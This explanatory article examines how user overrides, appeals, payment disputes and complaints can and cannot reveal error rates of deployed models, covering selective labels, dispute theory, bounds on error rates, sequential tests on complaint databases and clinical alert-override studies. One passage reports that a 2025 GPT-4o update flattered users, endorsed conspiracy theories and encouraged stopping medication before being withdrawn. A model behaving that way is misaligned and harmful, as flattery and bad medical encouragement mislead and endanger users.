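# User overrides, appeals and complaints as signals of error in deployed models

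## What overrides, appeals, disputes and complaints record

A deployed model is a statistical or machine-learning system whose outputs an organisation uses in its daily work, for example to approve card payments, remove posts from a platform, warn clinicians of sepsis or score loan applicants. Before release, developers estimate its error rate by comparing its outputs with known answers. After release, the organisation often no longer gets those answers and instead receives scattered objections, such as a physician dismissing a warning, a user asking for a deleted post to be restored or a borrower writing to a regulator.

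Objections provide information about a model's accuracy, but each one also depends on what the person could see, what they knew and how much effort they were willing to make. The same terms apply to rule-based software and to decisions that staff and software make together, because people object to those in much the same ways.

### Why errors go unmeasured

A bank learns whether a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks afterwards, when customers report charges they did not make. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and its true answer the "blind period"; for clinical models it can last months or years. Fraud teams commonly assume that a payment is genuine if the customer has not reported it within some days. Customer reports therefore also determine how payments are labelled, and a fraudulent charge that nobody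 notices goes into the data as a genuine one.

In other cases the decision itself prevents anyone from learning the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the pretrial risk scores that American judges consult to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, nobody will find out whether that defendant would have come back to court. A lender who turns down an applicant never sees whether she would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome (the "label") is visible only for people whom an earlier decision selected. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it in 2017, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and content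 moderation.

Medical outcomes can also be selectively missing. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) deals with models that predict acute coronary syndrome from an electrocardiogram, where the patient's characteristics, the clinician's judgement and the available resources all influence who gets a diagnostic test. For models that predict neurological recovery, treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes can be observed, so *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a decision-maker retraining only on the people it accepted can end up with a model arbitrarily far from the one it was looking for.

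Some decisions also have no later outcome to check them against. Whether a post breaks a platform's harassment rule is a judgement, and nobody makes it a second time unless someone asks for a review or the platform reviews a sample of its own decisions.

Organisations do have substitutes for true answers, mostly statistical checks on whether a model's inputs still resemble the data it learned from. Solozobov tested such checks by introducing artificial changes into a public set of about 590,000 card transactions. The checks caught every case in which the inputs shifted. They missed the case in which the inputs looked the same but their relation to fraud had changed, which no method that uses only inputs could have caught. A person who objects may know the missing fact, for instance that she never bought the item. Yet *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic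 and industry sources by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), found that detection techniques draw mainly on model inputs, predictions and reference datasets, with comparatively limited coverage of human feedback.

### Four signals

An override occurs when the person using a model's output acts against its recommendation or dismisses its alert. For example, prescribing software warns that two drugs interact, but the physician knows the patient has taken both for years, closes the warning and signs the order.

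An appeal is a formal request to have a decision reviewed, made by the person affected or someone acting for them. For example, a user might appeal after a platform's classifier removes their photograph as nudity.

A cardholder disputes a payment by telling the bank that the charge is wrong. If the bank forces the payment to be returned, the return is called a chargeback. A chargeback may mean that a fraud model approved a fraudulent payment, but it may also mean that a parcel never arrived, which has nothing to do with the model.

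A complaint is a report of a problem to a company, a regulator or a public database, and it does not necessarily lead to a review of the decision. For example, a rejected borrower might tell a consumer-finance regulator that a lender's scoring system gave her no usable reason for the rejection.

The table sets out the usual arrangement for each signal. Individual systems differ, especially in what they store.

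| Signal | Who objects | Which decisions they can see | What objecting costs them | Who judges the objection | What the record usually holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The operator: a clinician, judge, caseworker or fraud analyst | Every recommendation or alert on their screen, but no alert that the model failed to raise | Often one click, sometimes a typed reason; possible blame if the outcome is bad | Usually nobody at the time | The alert, the time, the action taken, perhaps a reason code |
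| Appeal | The affected person, or a relative, doctor or lawyer for them | Their own case, if the organisation tells them of it | Time, paperwork, evidence, a deadline | A reviewer at the same organisation, sometimes an outside body later | The original decision, the grounds, the result |
| Payment dispute | The cardholder | Charges on their own statement | A call or form, perhaps a wait for a new card | The bank, under card-network rules; the merchant may contest | The amount, the merchant, a reason code, who bore the loss |
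| Complaint | Anyone with an experience to report | Whatever happened to them or came to their notice | Writing an account, often with no personal remedy in prospect | Often nobody; a regulator may forward it to the company | A narrative, a category, a date, a company name, rarely the model's output |

Who collects the reports also affects what they contain. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reports sent to a system's operator, to an organisation that has bought the system, and to an outside body such as a government agency or charity. A hospital that buys software to write up consultations can keep each draft together with the clinician's edits, which show what the clinician thought was wrong. An outside body has to rely on the reporter's account.

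Dai and colleagues also describe a case with no system for collecting complaints. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The informal complaints worked because the fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. They would have been much less likely to work for a fault that affected a small group and produced dull screenshots.

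### From an error to a record

A wrong decision appears in these records only if somebody notices it, holds the system or its owner responsible, acts, gets a hearing, and has the result written down. Most of this sequence comes from the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) asked why so few of the wrongs people suffer reach a court, and divided the path into naming, blaming and claiming. None of their cases, which involve shipyard workers and house buyers, includes an automated decision, but the steps apply to such decisions with little change.

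Naming means saying to oneself that an experience was an injury. Shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years expected to have trouble breathing, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they stopped accepting this as normal. A job applicant whom a screening model ranks low may also not recognize an injury, because she hears nothing whether the score was wrong or fair. Operators also miss errors at this step through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. A clinician, for example, may never weigh a contrary test result shown on the same screen.

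Blaming turns the injury into a grievance: the person attributes it to someone's fault and believes that something could be done. A patient may notice that the insurer refused to pay but put it down to the terms of the policy and blame no one. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may not know their treatment was wrong until they can compare it with how others were treated. This is a particular problem with discrimination, which shows up in comparisons. People can also blame the wrong party. A patient who blames the doctor's billing office may complain there, so the insurer never receives the complaint.

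Claiming means taking the grievance to the party responsible and asking for a remedy. Many people tell only their family. For an operator, claiming may take a single click, which is one reason overrides are so much more common than appeals.

The institution handles the remaining steps. In Felstiner and colleagues' scheme, a claim becomes a dispute once the other side rejects all or part of it, and a delay counts as rejection if the claimant sees it as resistance. A case can drop out at this stage because the appeal missed a deadline or a call centre closed the ticket as a general enquiry. The cases that continue then have to fit a form. A physician with a good clinical reason for dismissing an alert picks "other" from a menu. An appeals department changes a decision in its own database, which has no link to the model's score or version, so the engineers never learn of the change.

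Losses compound from step to step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the remaining errors get through each of the five steps. Then about 3 errors in 100 reach the record. If 60 percent get through each step for another group of people, about 8 in 100 do. Even if the model made the same number of errors for both groups, the record would contain about two and a half times as many from the second group. The reporting rate is the overall probability that a person who suffers an error reports it, and it can't be calculated from the reports alone.

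Felstiner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical case in which 30 percent of people exposed to a certain dose of radiation will develop cancer, but only 10 percent of one exposed group know they are sick. A researcher can tell that two thirds of the cases have gone unnoticed only because the 30 percent figure comes from another source. Where documents exist, a researcher can sometimes get such a figure directly, for instance by checking loan contracts for unfair terms instead of waiting for buyers to object. Random audits of model decisions likewise estimate the error rate without relying on users to report errors.

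They also held that most cases drop out early, before any institution is involved, and concluded that cheaper courts and simpler procedures help people who already have a dispute. If social position has filtered out others at the naming and blaming stages, these reforms may widen the gap between the two groups. For the same reason, an insurer that shortens its appeal form could receive many more appeals and learn little about the patients who never understood that they could challenge a decision.

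People don't always go through the steps in order. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a synthesis of 572 articles that apply or cite the framework, describes people moving back and forth between steps, strongly influenced by their surroundings and by whom they talk to. For example, someone may learn that software made the original decision only when she reads the letter rejecting her appeal, and begin to see the whole matter differently.

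### Exit and voice

People who dislike a decision can also leave. Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* distinguishes exit, in which a dissatisfied customer or member goes elsewhere, from voice, in which they stay and try to change things. Overrides, appeals, disputes and complaints are all forms of voice. When a fraud model wrongly declines a shopper's card, she can exit by completing the purchase with another card, and the bank that declined the first card has no record of an objection. Operators also exit, in effect, when they stop opening the tool or close its alerts unread. The system may log those closed alerts as overrides even though nobody judged their content.

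In a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled assuming that voice (complaining) takes time, effort and perhaps money, while exit (leaving) generally takes none of these unless loyalty holds people back. If so, complaints should be rarest where leaving is easiest, whatever the error rate. Few appeals are therefore weaker evidence of few errors at a shopping site with many rivals than at a benefits agency, although claimants can give up there too. Hirschman also came to think that he had underrated voice, in part because the effort it takes can become a benefit. If some people find objecting worthwhile for its own sake, objections can increase while the model's accuracy stays the same.

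Usage figures do reflect users leaving, and Naveed and colleagues found monitoring systems that raise an alarm when user or business activity crosses a threshold. But a fall in activity does not identify any particular decision as wrong.

### Who could object to which errors

An adverse error is a wrong decision that harms the person it is about, such as a wrongful denial. A favourable error, such as an overpayment or a loan to someone who did not qualify, benefits that person. Appeals come almost entirely from people who believe they have suffered an adverse error. People who are overpaid have good reason not to report it, so evidence on favourable errors has to come mainly from audits. An error that favours the subject of a decision can still harm someone else. When a platform wrongly leaves up a threatening post, the author benefits and the target is harmed. The target may be able to report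 the post but have no right to appeal.

Liu and colleagues note that decision-makers, such as operators, can act on an algorithm's recommendation, while its subjects can only respond, appeal or contest. An operator sees many cases, can compare them, and usually doesn't gain or lose from an error as the subject does. Overrides can therefore, in principle, catch errors that favour the subject as well as errors that harm them. How well they do so depends on the detection rate, which is the probability that a user overrides a wrong recommendation, and the false override rate, which is the probability that a user overrides a correct one.

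But operators can dismiss only the alerts a model raises. In an external evaluation cited by Liu and colleagues, the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital early-warning system, raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalised patients but failed to identify 67 percent of those with sepsis. Clinicians' dismissals could reveal something about the 18 percent, but not about the sepsis patients the model missed.

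An override does not always mean that the user thought the model was wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which caseworkers largely ignored suggestions about which labour-market programme would suit each jobseeker. They also note that front-line staff may disregard a tool because they disagree with its goals. A judge who thinks a risk score is accurate may still release the defendant because she gives more weight to liberty than the tool's designers did.

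### What each rate is divided by

The override rate is the share of a model's recommendations or alerts that its users override. The denominator counts outputs, and several outputs can concern the same patient or decision. If software repeats one warning ten times during a hospital stay, and the physician dismisses it nine times and then changes the prescription, the override rate is 90 percent even though the physician eventually followed the warning.

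The appeal rate is the share of appealable decisions that are appealed. The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals, excluding pending and withdrawn ones, in which the reviewer changes the original decision wholly or partly. For example, an insurer might issue 100,000 appealable denials in a year. Patients appeal 1,000 of them, and by December the insurer has decided 900 of those appeals and changed the original decision in 450. The appeal rate is 1 percent, the reversal rate is 50 percent, and the changed decisions make up 0.45 percent of the 100,000 denials.

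None of these figures is the insurer's error rate. The 50 percent covers only patients who appealed and got an answer, who may have had unusually strong cases. The 0.45 percent would be the error rate only if every reversal corrected a mistake and every other denial was correct, but some reversals happen because the patient sent in a document later. Estimating the error rate from such figures requires assumptions about who objects and how well the reviewers judge.

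A bank can calculate the rate of payment disputes because it knows the total number of transactions. A public complaints database often has no such total, because it receives reports but no count of the people who used the system without reporting anything. The method that Dai, Gradu and colleagues propose for finding harm in such databases therefore assumes that the administrator knows the make-up of the whole eligible population, for example everyone who applied for a loan. Without knowing the number of applications, a regulator that receives twice as many complaints about a lender as last year cannot tell whether the lender made more mistakes or handled more applications.

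## What a rate of overrides or appeals can show in theory

An organisation that logs overrides knows how often its staff rejected a model's recommendations. It would like to know how often the model was wrong, which is a different quantity, and a short formula links the two. Call the model's error rate e, meaning the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Call the detection rate s and the false override rate f. Staff override a share s of the wrong recommendations and a share f of the right ones, so the override rate o is

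o = s·e + f·(1 − e)

Rearranging gives the error rate:

e = (o − f) / (s − f)

The organisation observes only o, so it has one equation and three unknowns. If o is 10 percent, the model could be perfect, with staff wrongly rejecting one recommendation in ten, or every recommendation could be wrong, with staff overriding only one in ten. Any error rate between these extremes also fits, given suitable values of s and f. If staff override right and wrong recommendations equally often, for instance because they close alerts unread, then s equals f and the override rate does not depend on the model's accuracy.

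With an added assumption, the override rate sets a limit on the model's error rate. Suppose staff override 10 percent of recommendations. If they never override a right recommendation (f is zero), the error rate is at least 10 percent. If they override every wrong one (s is 1), the error rate is at most 10 percent. A manager who takes a low override rate as proof of an accurate model is assuming, usually without noticing, that staff catch every error. Experiments that plant known errors can measure s and f, though users may behave differently in an experiment than in ordinary work.

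Small mistakes about f also change the estimated error rate a lot. Suppose the organisation knows that staff catch 80 percent of errors, and the override rate is again 10 percent. If f is 2 percent, the formula gives an error rate of 10.3 percent. If f is 9 percent, it gives 1.4 percent. Most recommendations are right in both cases, so even a low false override rate produces many of the overrides.

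### Two hospitals with the same override rate

Take two invented hospitals, each using a model that makes 1,000 recommendations.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff override | 40 | 80 |
| Right recommendations that staff override | 60 | 20 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| False override rate | 6.3% | 2.5% |
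| Share of overrides that are justified | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong recommendations that staff follow | 10 | 120 |

The override rates are identical, yet B's model makes four times as many errors as A's, and B's staff miss twelve times as many. Asking experts to check the overrides would make the comparison more misleading. They would find 80 percent of B's overrides justified but only 40 percent of A's, and might conclude that A's staff were too quick to reject good advice. But the justified share is s·e/o, which rises with the model's error rate, so B's staff look discerning partly because their model makes more errors.

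Checking the overrides does set limits on the error rate. If a share p of them is justified, at least p·o of all recommendations were wrong, and at least (1 − p)·o were right. The error rate is therefore between 4 and 94 percent at A, and between 8 and 98 percent at B. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 900 recommendations at each hospital that staff followed and nobody checked. A random sample of 100 of those would contain about one error at A and about 13 at B, so auditing that many would probably show which hospital had the worse model.

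### When the override rate falls

The same problem can arise when a hospital follows one model over time. Suppose staff override 12.5 percent of recommendations one year and 8 percent the next. The table shows the first year and three possible explanations for the fall, again with invented numbers for 1,000 recommendations.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Wrong ones followed |
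|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 80 | 45 | 12.5% | 20 |
| The model improves | 40 | 32 | 48 | 8% | 8 |
| Staff pay less attention | 100 | 50 | 30 | 8% | 50 |
| Staff stop rejecting good advice | 100 | 80 | 0 | 8% | 20 |

The number of errors that reach patients falls by more than half in one case, more than doubles in another and stays the same in the third. Expert review of the overrides could again be misleading, because the share of overrides that are justified falls from 64 to 40 percent when the model improves, but only to 62.5 percent when staff stop paying attention.

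A change in the override rate is better evidence when s and f have had no time to change. If both stay fixed, the override rate changes by (s − f) times the change in the error rate, so a rise in one means a rise in the other as long as staff override wrong recommendations more often than right ones. If a vendor installs a new version overnight and the same staff, using the same screens, override twice as much the next morning, the new version is the most likely cause. A slow decline over a year is much harder to interpret, because staff may have come to trust the model and stopped checking it. Comparing two hospitals is harder still, since they differ in staff, workload and patients.

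### Limits on the error rate from appeals

Appeals remove some of the uncertainty because a reviewer looks at each objection. Suppose people appeal a share a of an organisation's adverse decisions, and reviewers reverse a share r of the decisions appealed. Assume that every appeal gets an answer and that the reviewers are always right. Then a·r of all the adverse decisions are known to be wrong, a·(1 − r) are known to be right, and the remaining 1 − a have not been reviewed. The total share of wrong decisions is therefore between a·r, if all the unreviewed decisions were right, and a·r + (1 − a), if they were all wrong.

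With an appeal rate of 10 percent and a reversal rate of 60 percent, the share of wrong decisions lies somewhere between 6 and 96 percent. The width of this range in percentage points is 100 minus the appeal rate in percent, or 90 here, regardless of the reversal rate. For an insurer whose patients appeal 1 percent of denials, the range is 99 points wide. These limits cover only decisions that people could appeal, so they leave out errors in a person's favour.

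Assumptions about who appeals narrow the range. If people with wrongful decisions are at least as likely to appeal as people with correct ones, errors cannot be more common among unappealed decisions than among appealed ones, and the upper limit drops from 96 to 60 percent. The error rate would be 60 percent if people appealed at random, and 6 percent if everyone who suffered an error appealed. The same two published figures are therefore consistent with a tenfold range of error rates, even under fairly reasonable assumptions about who appeals.

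Reviewers make mistakes too. Let r be the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, q the chance that they reverse a wrong decision, and t the chance that they reverse a right one. The share of appealed decisions that were wrong is then (r − t)/(q − t), which is the override formula with reviewers in place of staff. Suppose r is 60 percent. If reviewers are deferential, reversing 60 percent of wrong decisions and no right ones, every appealed decision was wrong. If they are lenient, reversing every wrong decision and 40 percent of right ones, only a third of the appealed decisions were wrong.

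### Whether appellants know that a decision is wrong

Appeals would be excellent evidence of error if people knew when a decision was wrong and appealed only then. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) used this idea to explain why legal systems have courts of appeal. Litigants have information about mistaken decisions, and using it through an appeals process costs less than making every trial accurate, because the higher court hears only some cases.

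He set out the argument again in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (2003). A litigant appeals if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose an appeal is worth $80,000 on average to someone who has suffered an error, and $30,000 to someone whose case the court decided correctly, because higher courts sometimes reverse correct decisions. If an appeal costs $10,000, both will appeal. If it costs $100,000, neither will. At any cost between $30,000 and $80,000, only the first litigant appeals, and the appeals court receives all of the errors and nothing else. Shavell calls this outcome separation. In symbols, if g is the gain from winning and c the cost of appealing, separation requires

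t·g < c < q·g

Wrong decisions are more likely to be reversed than correct ones (q is greater than t), so some cost always satisfies this condition, and the state can set that cost by charging a fee or paying a subsidy. In the $10,000 case, a fee of $40,000 would be enough.

Under separation, everyone who received a wrong decision would appeal and no one else would. The share of decisions that people appealed would then equal the share that were wrong, and the reversal rate would measure only how good the reviewers were. But no platform or insurer sets the difficulty of appealing to achieve separation. When a single tap sends an appeal, users whose posts broke the rules will appeal too. A patient may accept the denial of a $40 claim, even though she knows it is wrong, if an appeal takes an afternoon of paperwork. The burden of appealing and the gain from winning also vary from person to person,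 so no single fee could separate everyone.

Shavell notes a more basic limit, that litigants may be unable to tell whether the court made an error. His argument therefore applies best when the person knows the decisive fact, as when a cardholder knows whether she made a purchase, or a user knows that the photograph a classifier removed shows his own child at the beach. The argument applies poorly to a credit applicant who does not know which variables lowered her score.

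Real courts fall well short of separation. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010), Shavell notes that about three quarters of appeals in the United States fail. If only wronged litigants appealed, that figure would mean appeals courts missed most of the errors in front of them. He attributes much of the failure rate to appeals with poor prospects, which appellants have too little reason to avoid because they don't pay the other side's costs or the court's. He proposes letting appellants first ask for a cheaper preliminary review, in which the court decides whether the case deserves a full appeal.

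Separation could undermine itself. If only wronged people appeal, a reviewer who realises this should reverse every appealed decision, which gives everyone a reason to appeal. Schwartz criticised Shavell's model on related grounds in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*. Shavell (1996) replied in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* that the dispute concerned his assumption that appeals judges consider only what happened at trial and draw no conclusion from the fact that someone appealed. He argued that courts do follow such a rule, since they restrict the evidence to the trial record. An insurer's reviewers may follow no such rule. If they start to assume that anyone who appeals has a valid complaint, the reversal rate will rise even though the original decisions are no worse.

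The argument is further limited because Shavell's mechanism usually reveals only a model's adverse errors. In a lawsuit, an error in either direction leaves one side disappointed and able to appeal, but a model's favourable errors usually leave nobody in that position.

### Which disputes reach a decision

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) studied how the parties to a lawsuit choose between settling and going to trial, a choice that comes before any appeal. They argued that cases that reach trial differ systematically from those that settle, so researchers cannot treat trial results as typical of all disputes.

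Their model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff would win cases on one side of the standard and lose those on the other. Each party estimates the case's position with some random error and uses that estimate to work out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of that chance exceeds the defendant's by more than (C − S)/J, where C is their combined cost of a trial, S their combined cost of settling and J the sum at stake. Otherwise a settlement exists that both prefer to a trial.

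Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, use an example to explain why trials contain a disproportionate number of close cases. A plaintiff thinks her case sits exactly on the legal standard and gives herself a 50 percent chance of winning. The defendant places the case one standard deviation lower and gives her 16 percent, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both estimates move two standard deviations further in the defendant's favour, the parties disagree about the facts as much as before, but the chances fall to 2.2 and 0.1 percent and the gap shrinks to about two points. If the extra cost of a trial over a settlement is 20 percent of the sum at stake, the first case goes to trial and the second settles.

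Priest and Klein also predicted that as the parties' estimates become more accurate, only the closest cases remain in dispute, and the plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches 50 percent whatever the legal standard and the mix of underlying disputes. This requires both parties to have the same amount at stake, and it also depends on what each of them knows. Shavell gives an example in which 99 percent of defendants are liable and settle, while the other 1 percent go to trial and win. An observer in the courtroom would see defendants win every case and could conclude that defendants are rarely at fault.

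The evidence for the general claim that trials are unrepresentative is stronger than the evidence for the prediction of 50 percent. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies of trial success rates find some other figure, though Joel Waldfogel found rates very close to 50 percent where few cases went to trial. The direction of the bias also varies. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts read medical malpractice files, including those of settled claims, and found that 10 percent of the claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of the claims without one. Klerman found the opposite in thirteenth-century private prosecutions. For a time, judges sent cases to a jury even after the parties had settled, and juries convicted in 37 percent of the settled cases and 82 percent of the others. Anyone who estimated the merit of all claims from trials alone would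 have underestimated it in the malpractice cases and overestimated it in the medieval ones.

*Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) is a notable exception. It compares settlements with court awards in New York and finds their averages and distributions strikingly similar. This may mean that hardly any selection took place, but the paper also shows that generalised versions of the usual models, in which selection does occur, could produce the same data.

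In *Case Selection After the Trial*, Seabury used survey data on what happened after verdicts in California and New York between 2001 and 2004. He found that selection strongly influenced which cases an appellate court finally resolved, and that the defendant's financial resources mattered a great deal. This is a reason to expect appeals to depend on money as well as merit.

Priest and Klein's mechanism depends on bargaining, and most appeals against a model's decision involve none. A user whose post a platform has removed cannot negotiate a partial restoration. There is therefore no reason to expect a reversal rate of 50 percent, and a rate near 50 percent does not show that the system is working normally. The theory fits payment disputes better, because a merchant can concede the clear cases and contest the doubtful ones. A bank that studied only contested disputes would then see unusually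 difficult cases.

An organisation can lower its reversal rate by correcting obvious errors informally before they reach appeal. Suppose 1,000 patients object to a denial and 500 of the denials are wrong. If all of them appeal and reviewers are accurate, the reversal rate is 50 percent. If a call centre first fixes 400 of the wrong denials over the phone, the other 600 cases go to formal appeal and reviewers reverse 100 of them. The reversal rate falls to 17 percent, even though the model made the same errors. The published rate then understates how often the objectors were right, so it is unsafe to treat a reversal rate as an upper limit on the share of wrong decisions without knowing what happens before an appeal.

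Priest and Klein thought selection was so strong that no one could infer the quality of the underlying cases from success rates at trial. Klerman and Lee disagree. Priest and Klein assumed that about 99 percent of American cases settle, but later research put the figure at around two thirds, so selection is only partial. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue tested whether success rates track case quality, using employment discrimination cases. They expected workers to bring weaker cases during recessions, when new jobs are scarce, and the success rate at trial did fall. By analogy, a sudden change in an insurer's reversal rate deserves investigation even if its level cannot be converted into an error rate.

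### Groups that appear too often among reports

A regulator may want to know only whether a system harms one group more than others, which requires less information than estimating an overall error rate. Dai and colleagues' work on individual reports as collective evidence shows how far a complaints database can answer that question when its administrator knows the make-up of the eligible population.

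They start from what they call the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. Let R mean that a person files a report, Y that the person suffers the harm and G that the person belongs to the group. The ratio is P(R)/P(Y) for the whole population and P(R|G)/P(Y|G) for the group. Dividing the group's ratio by the population's gives

relative reporting = [P(R|G) / P(R)] ÷ [P(Y|G) / P(Y)]

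The second bracket is the group's relative risk, meaning how often its members suffer the harm compared with the average person. The first looks unobservable, but by Bayes' rule it equals P(G|R)/P(G), the group's share of the reports divided by its share of the population. The administrator knows both of those. Rearranging gives

relative risk = over-representation among reports ÷ relative reporting

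If a group's over-representation among reporters is at least β and its relative reporting is at most b, its relative risk is at least β/b. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of loan applicants and 35 percent of the people who report a wrongful denial, an over-representation of 1.75. If it files at most 25 percent more reports per wrongful denial than average, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, so its members are wrongly denied at least 40 percent more often than the average applicant.

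The proof holds even if some reports are mistaken. A group that files many mistaken reports has a higher report-to-incidence ratio, and b must be large enough to allow for it. The conclusion weakens quickly as b grows. If the group might report at 1.75 times the average ratio, the guaranteed relative risk falls to 1, which means no excess harm. If it might report at twice the average, the guarantee falls to 0.875, and the group could suffer less harm than other people.

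A second result recovers the rate of harm itself, and its algebra is that of the override formula:

rate of harm = (over-representation − false reporting) / (true reporting − false reporting)

Here true reporting is the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and false reporting is the rate at which unharmed members report, both divided by the population's average reporting rate. When a group is over-represented 1.5 times, half of it has been harmed if its harmed members report at twice the average rate and its unharmed members report at the average rate. As with overrides, this calculation needs two numbers that the reports don't contain.

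### Testing reports as they arrive

Reports come in one at a time, and an administrator who ran an ordinary significance test after each one would eventually get a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which allow for repeated looks at the data. Two of these tests count the reports from each group and raise an alarm when the count passes a threshold that grows with the total number of reports, while a third works like a series of bets.

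The algorithm works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets repeatedly that the next report will come from the group. The odds are set so that the bets are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly β times its share of the population, and unfavourable if it is smaller. If the group makes up 20 percent of the population and β is 1.5, the share to beat is 30 percent. With a moderate stake, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.35 and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. At a true share of 30 percent, the gambler has no expected profit, and by a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the group's share is higher than 30 percent. The algorithm adjusts the stake as reports arrive, and it requires a larger fortune when it tests more groups at once. With 29 groups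 and a 10 percent limit on the chance of any false alarm, the gambler needs $290.

The tests were first applied to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the American government's vaccine database, which combines voluntary reports from patients with mandatory ones from health professionals and manufacturers. Population shares came from government figures on vaccine coverage, but the share for each combination of age and sex had to be estimated by multiplying separate totals. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. With β at 2, the betting version flagged them after 61 reports, which would have been on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest excess risk.

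The result shows that the method can find a real disparity quickly, but the conditions were favourable. Doctors had already published cases that gave a reason to look at myocarditis, and health professionals had a duty to report. The choice of β also depended on the assumption that no group filed mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. Publicity about heart inflammation in young men could also have raised their reporting rate, and the test could not have distinguished that from a higher risk.

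The second application used 2019 mortgage applications to three of the largest American lenders, covering about 183,000 applicants and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. A denial counted as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints existed for these loans, so the study simulated them in three ways. In the first, rejected applicants with healthier finances complained more often, from 10 percent in the worst category to 90 percent in the best. In the second, every rejected applicant complained. In the third, rejected applicants with worse finances complained more often. The lending data contained the actual outcomes, which made it possible to check whether the flagged groups had suffered more of these harmful denials.

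With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on the simulation, and the first group it flagged had a true relative risk of about 1.7. Raising β to 1.8, which required stronger evidence, increased the average to between 4,629 and 16,425 reports. Alarms came soonest when the applicants with the worst finances complained most, but the groups flagged in that simulation were less severely harmed.

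One of the counting tests, which uses an approximation that strictly holds only for large numbers of reports, also failed in a simulation. With β at 1.6 and the applicants with the worst finances complaining most, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, below the target of at least 1.2. With that target, a β of 1.6 allows a group's report-to-incidence ratio to be at most a third above the average, but the highest group's ratio in the simulation was 2.7 times the average. The other two tests still flagged badly harmed groups under the same conditions, although the mathematics did not guarantee that they would.

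The whole inference depends on the limit b, and a regulator with a real database could not have run this check, because calculating a group's report-to-incidence ratio requires the number of harmful events, which the regulator is trying to find out. Suppose a group is over-represented in the reports by a factor of 1.75. Its members may suffer 1.75 times the average harm and report it as readily as everyone else, or they may suffer average harm and report it 1.75 times as readily. Both explanations produce the same reports, so collecting more of them would measure the 1.75 more precisely without showing which explanation is right. In some databases, several people report the same incident, and the number of duplicates helps to show how readily people report. Otherwise the limit has to come from outside the database, for instance from an audit that counts harmful events whether or not anyone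 complained.

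## Clinicians' overrides checked by expert review

Much of the evidence on whether overrides are justified comes from medication alerts. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software compares it with the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds, for example, a listed allergy or a dose too high for damaged kidneys. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the alert. Researchers sample overridden alerts from the log and have pharmacists or physicians read each patient's chart to decide whether the override was appropriate.

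Nearly all of these alerts come from fixed rules written by a software supplier or a hospital committee, so the studies reveal little about the accuracy of current AI models. They are still useful for testing the override rate as a signal of error, because they compare it with an independent judgement of the same overrides.

Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73.3 percent of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions, and reviewers considered about 60 percent of the overrides appropriate. An earlier outpatient study by the same team covered 157,483 alerts on about 2 million medication orders. Doctors overrode 52.6 percent of the alerts, and reviewers who checked 600 of the overrides found 53 percent appropriate.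 If those 600 were representative, out of every 100 alerts doctors rightly overrode about 28, wrongly overrode about 25 and accepted the other 47, which the reviewers did not check.

Between July 2016 and April 2017, staff in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode 88.5 percent of 24,231 alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6 percent appropriate.

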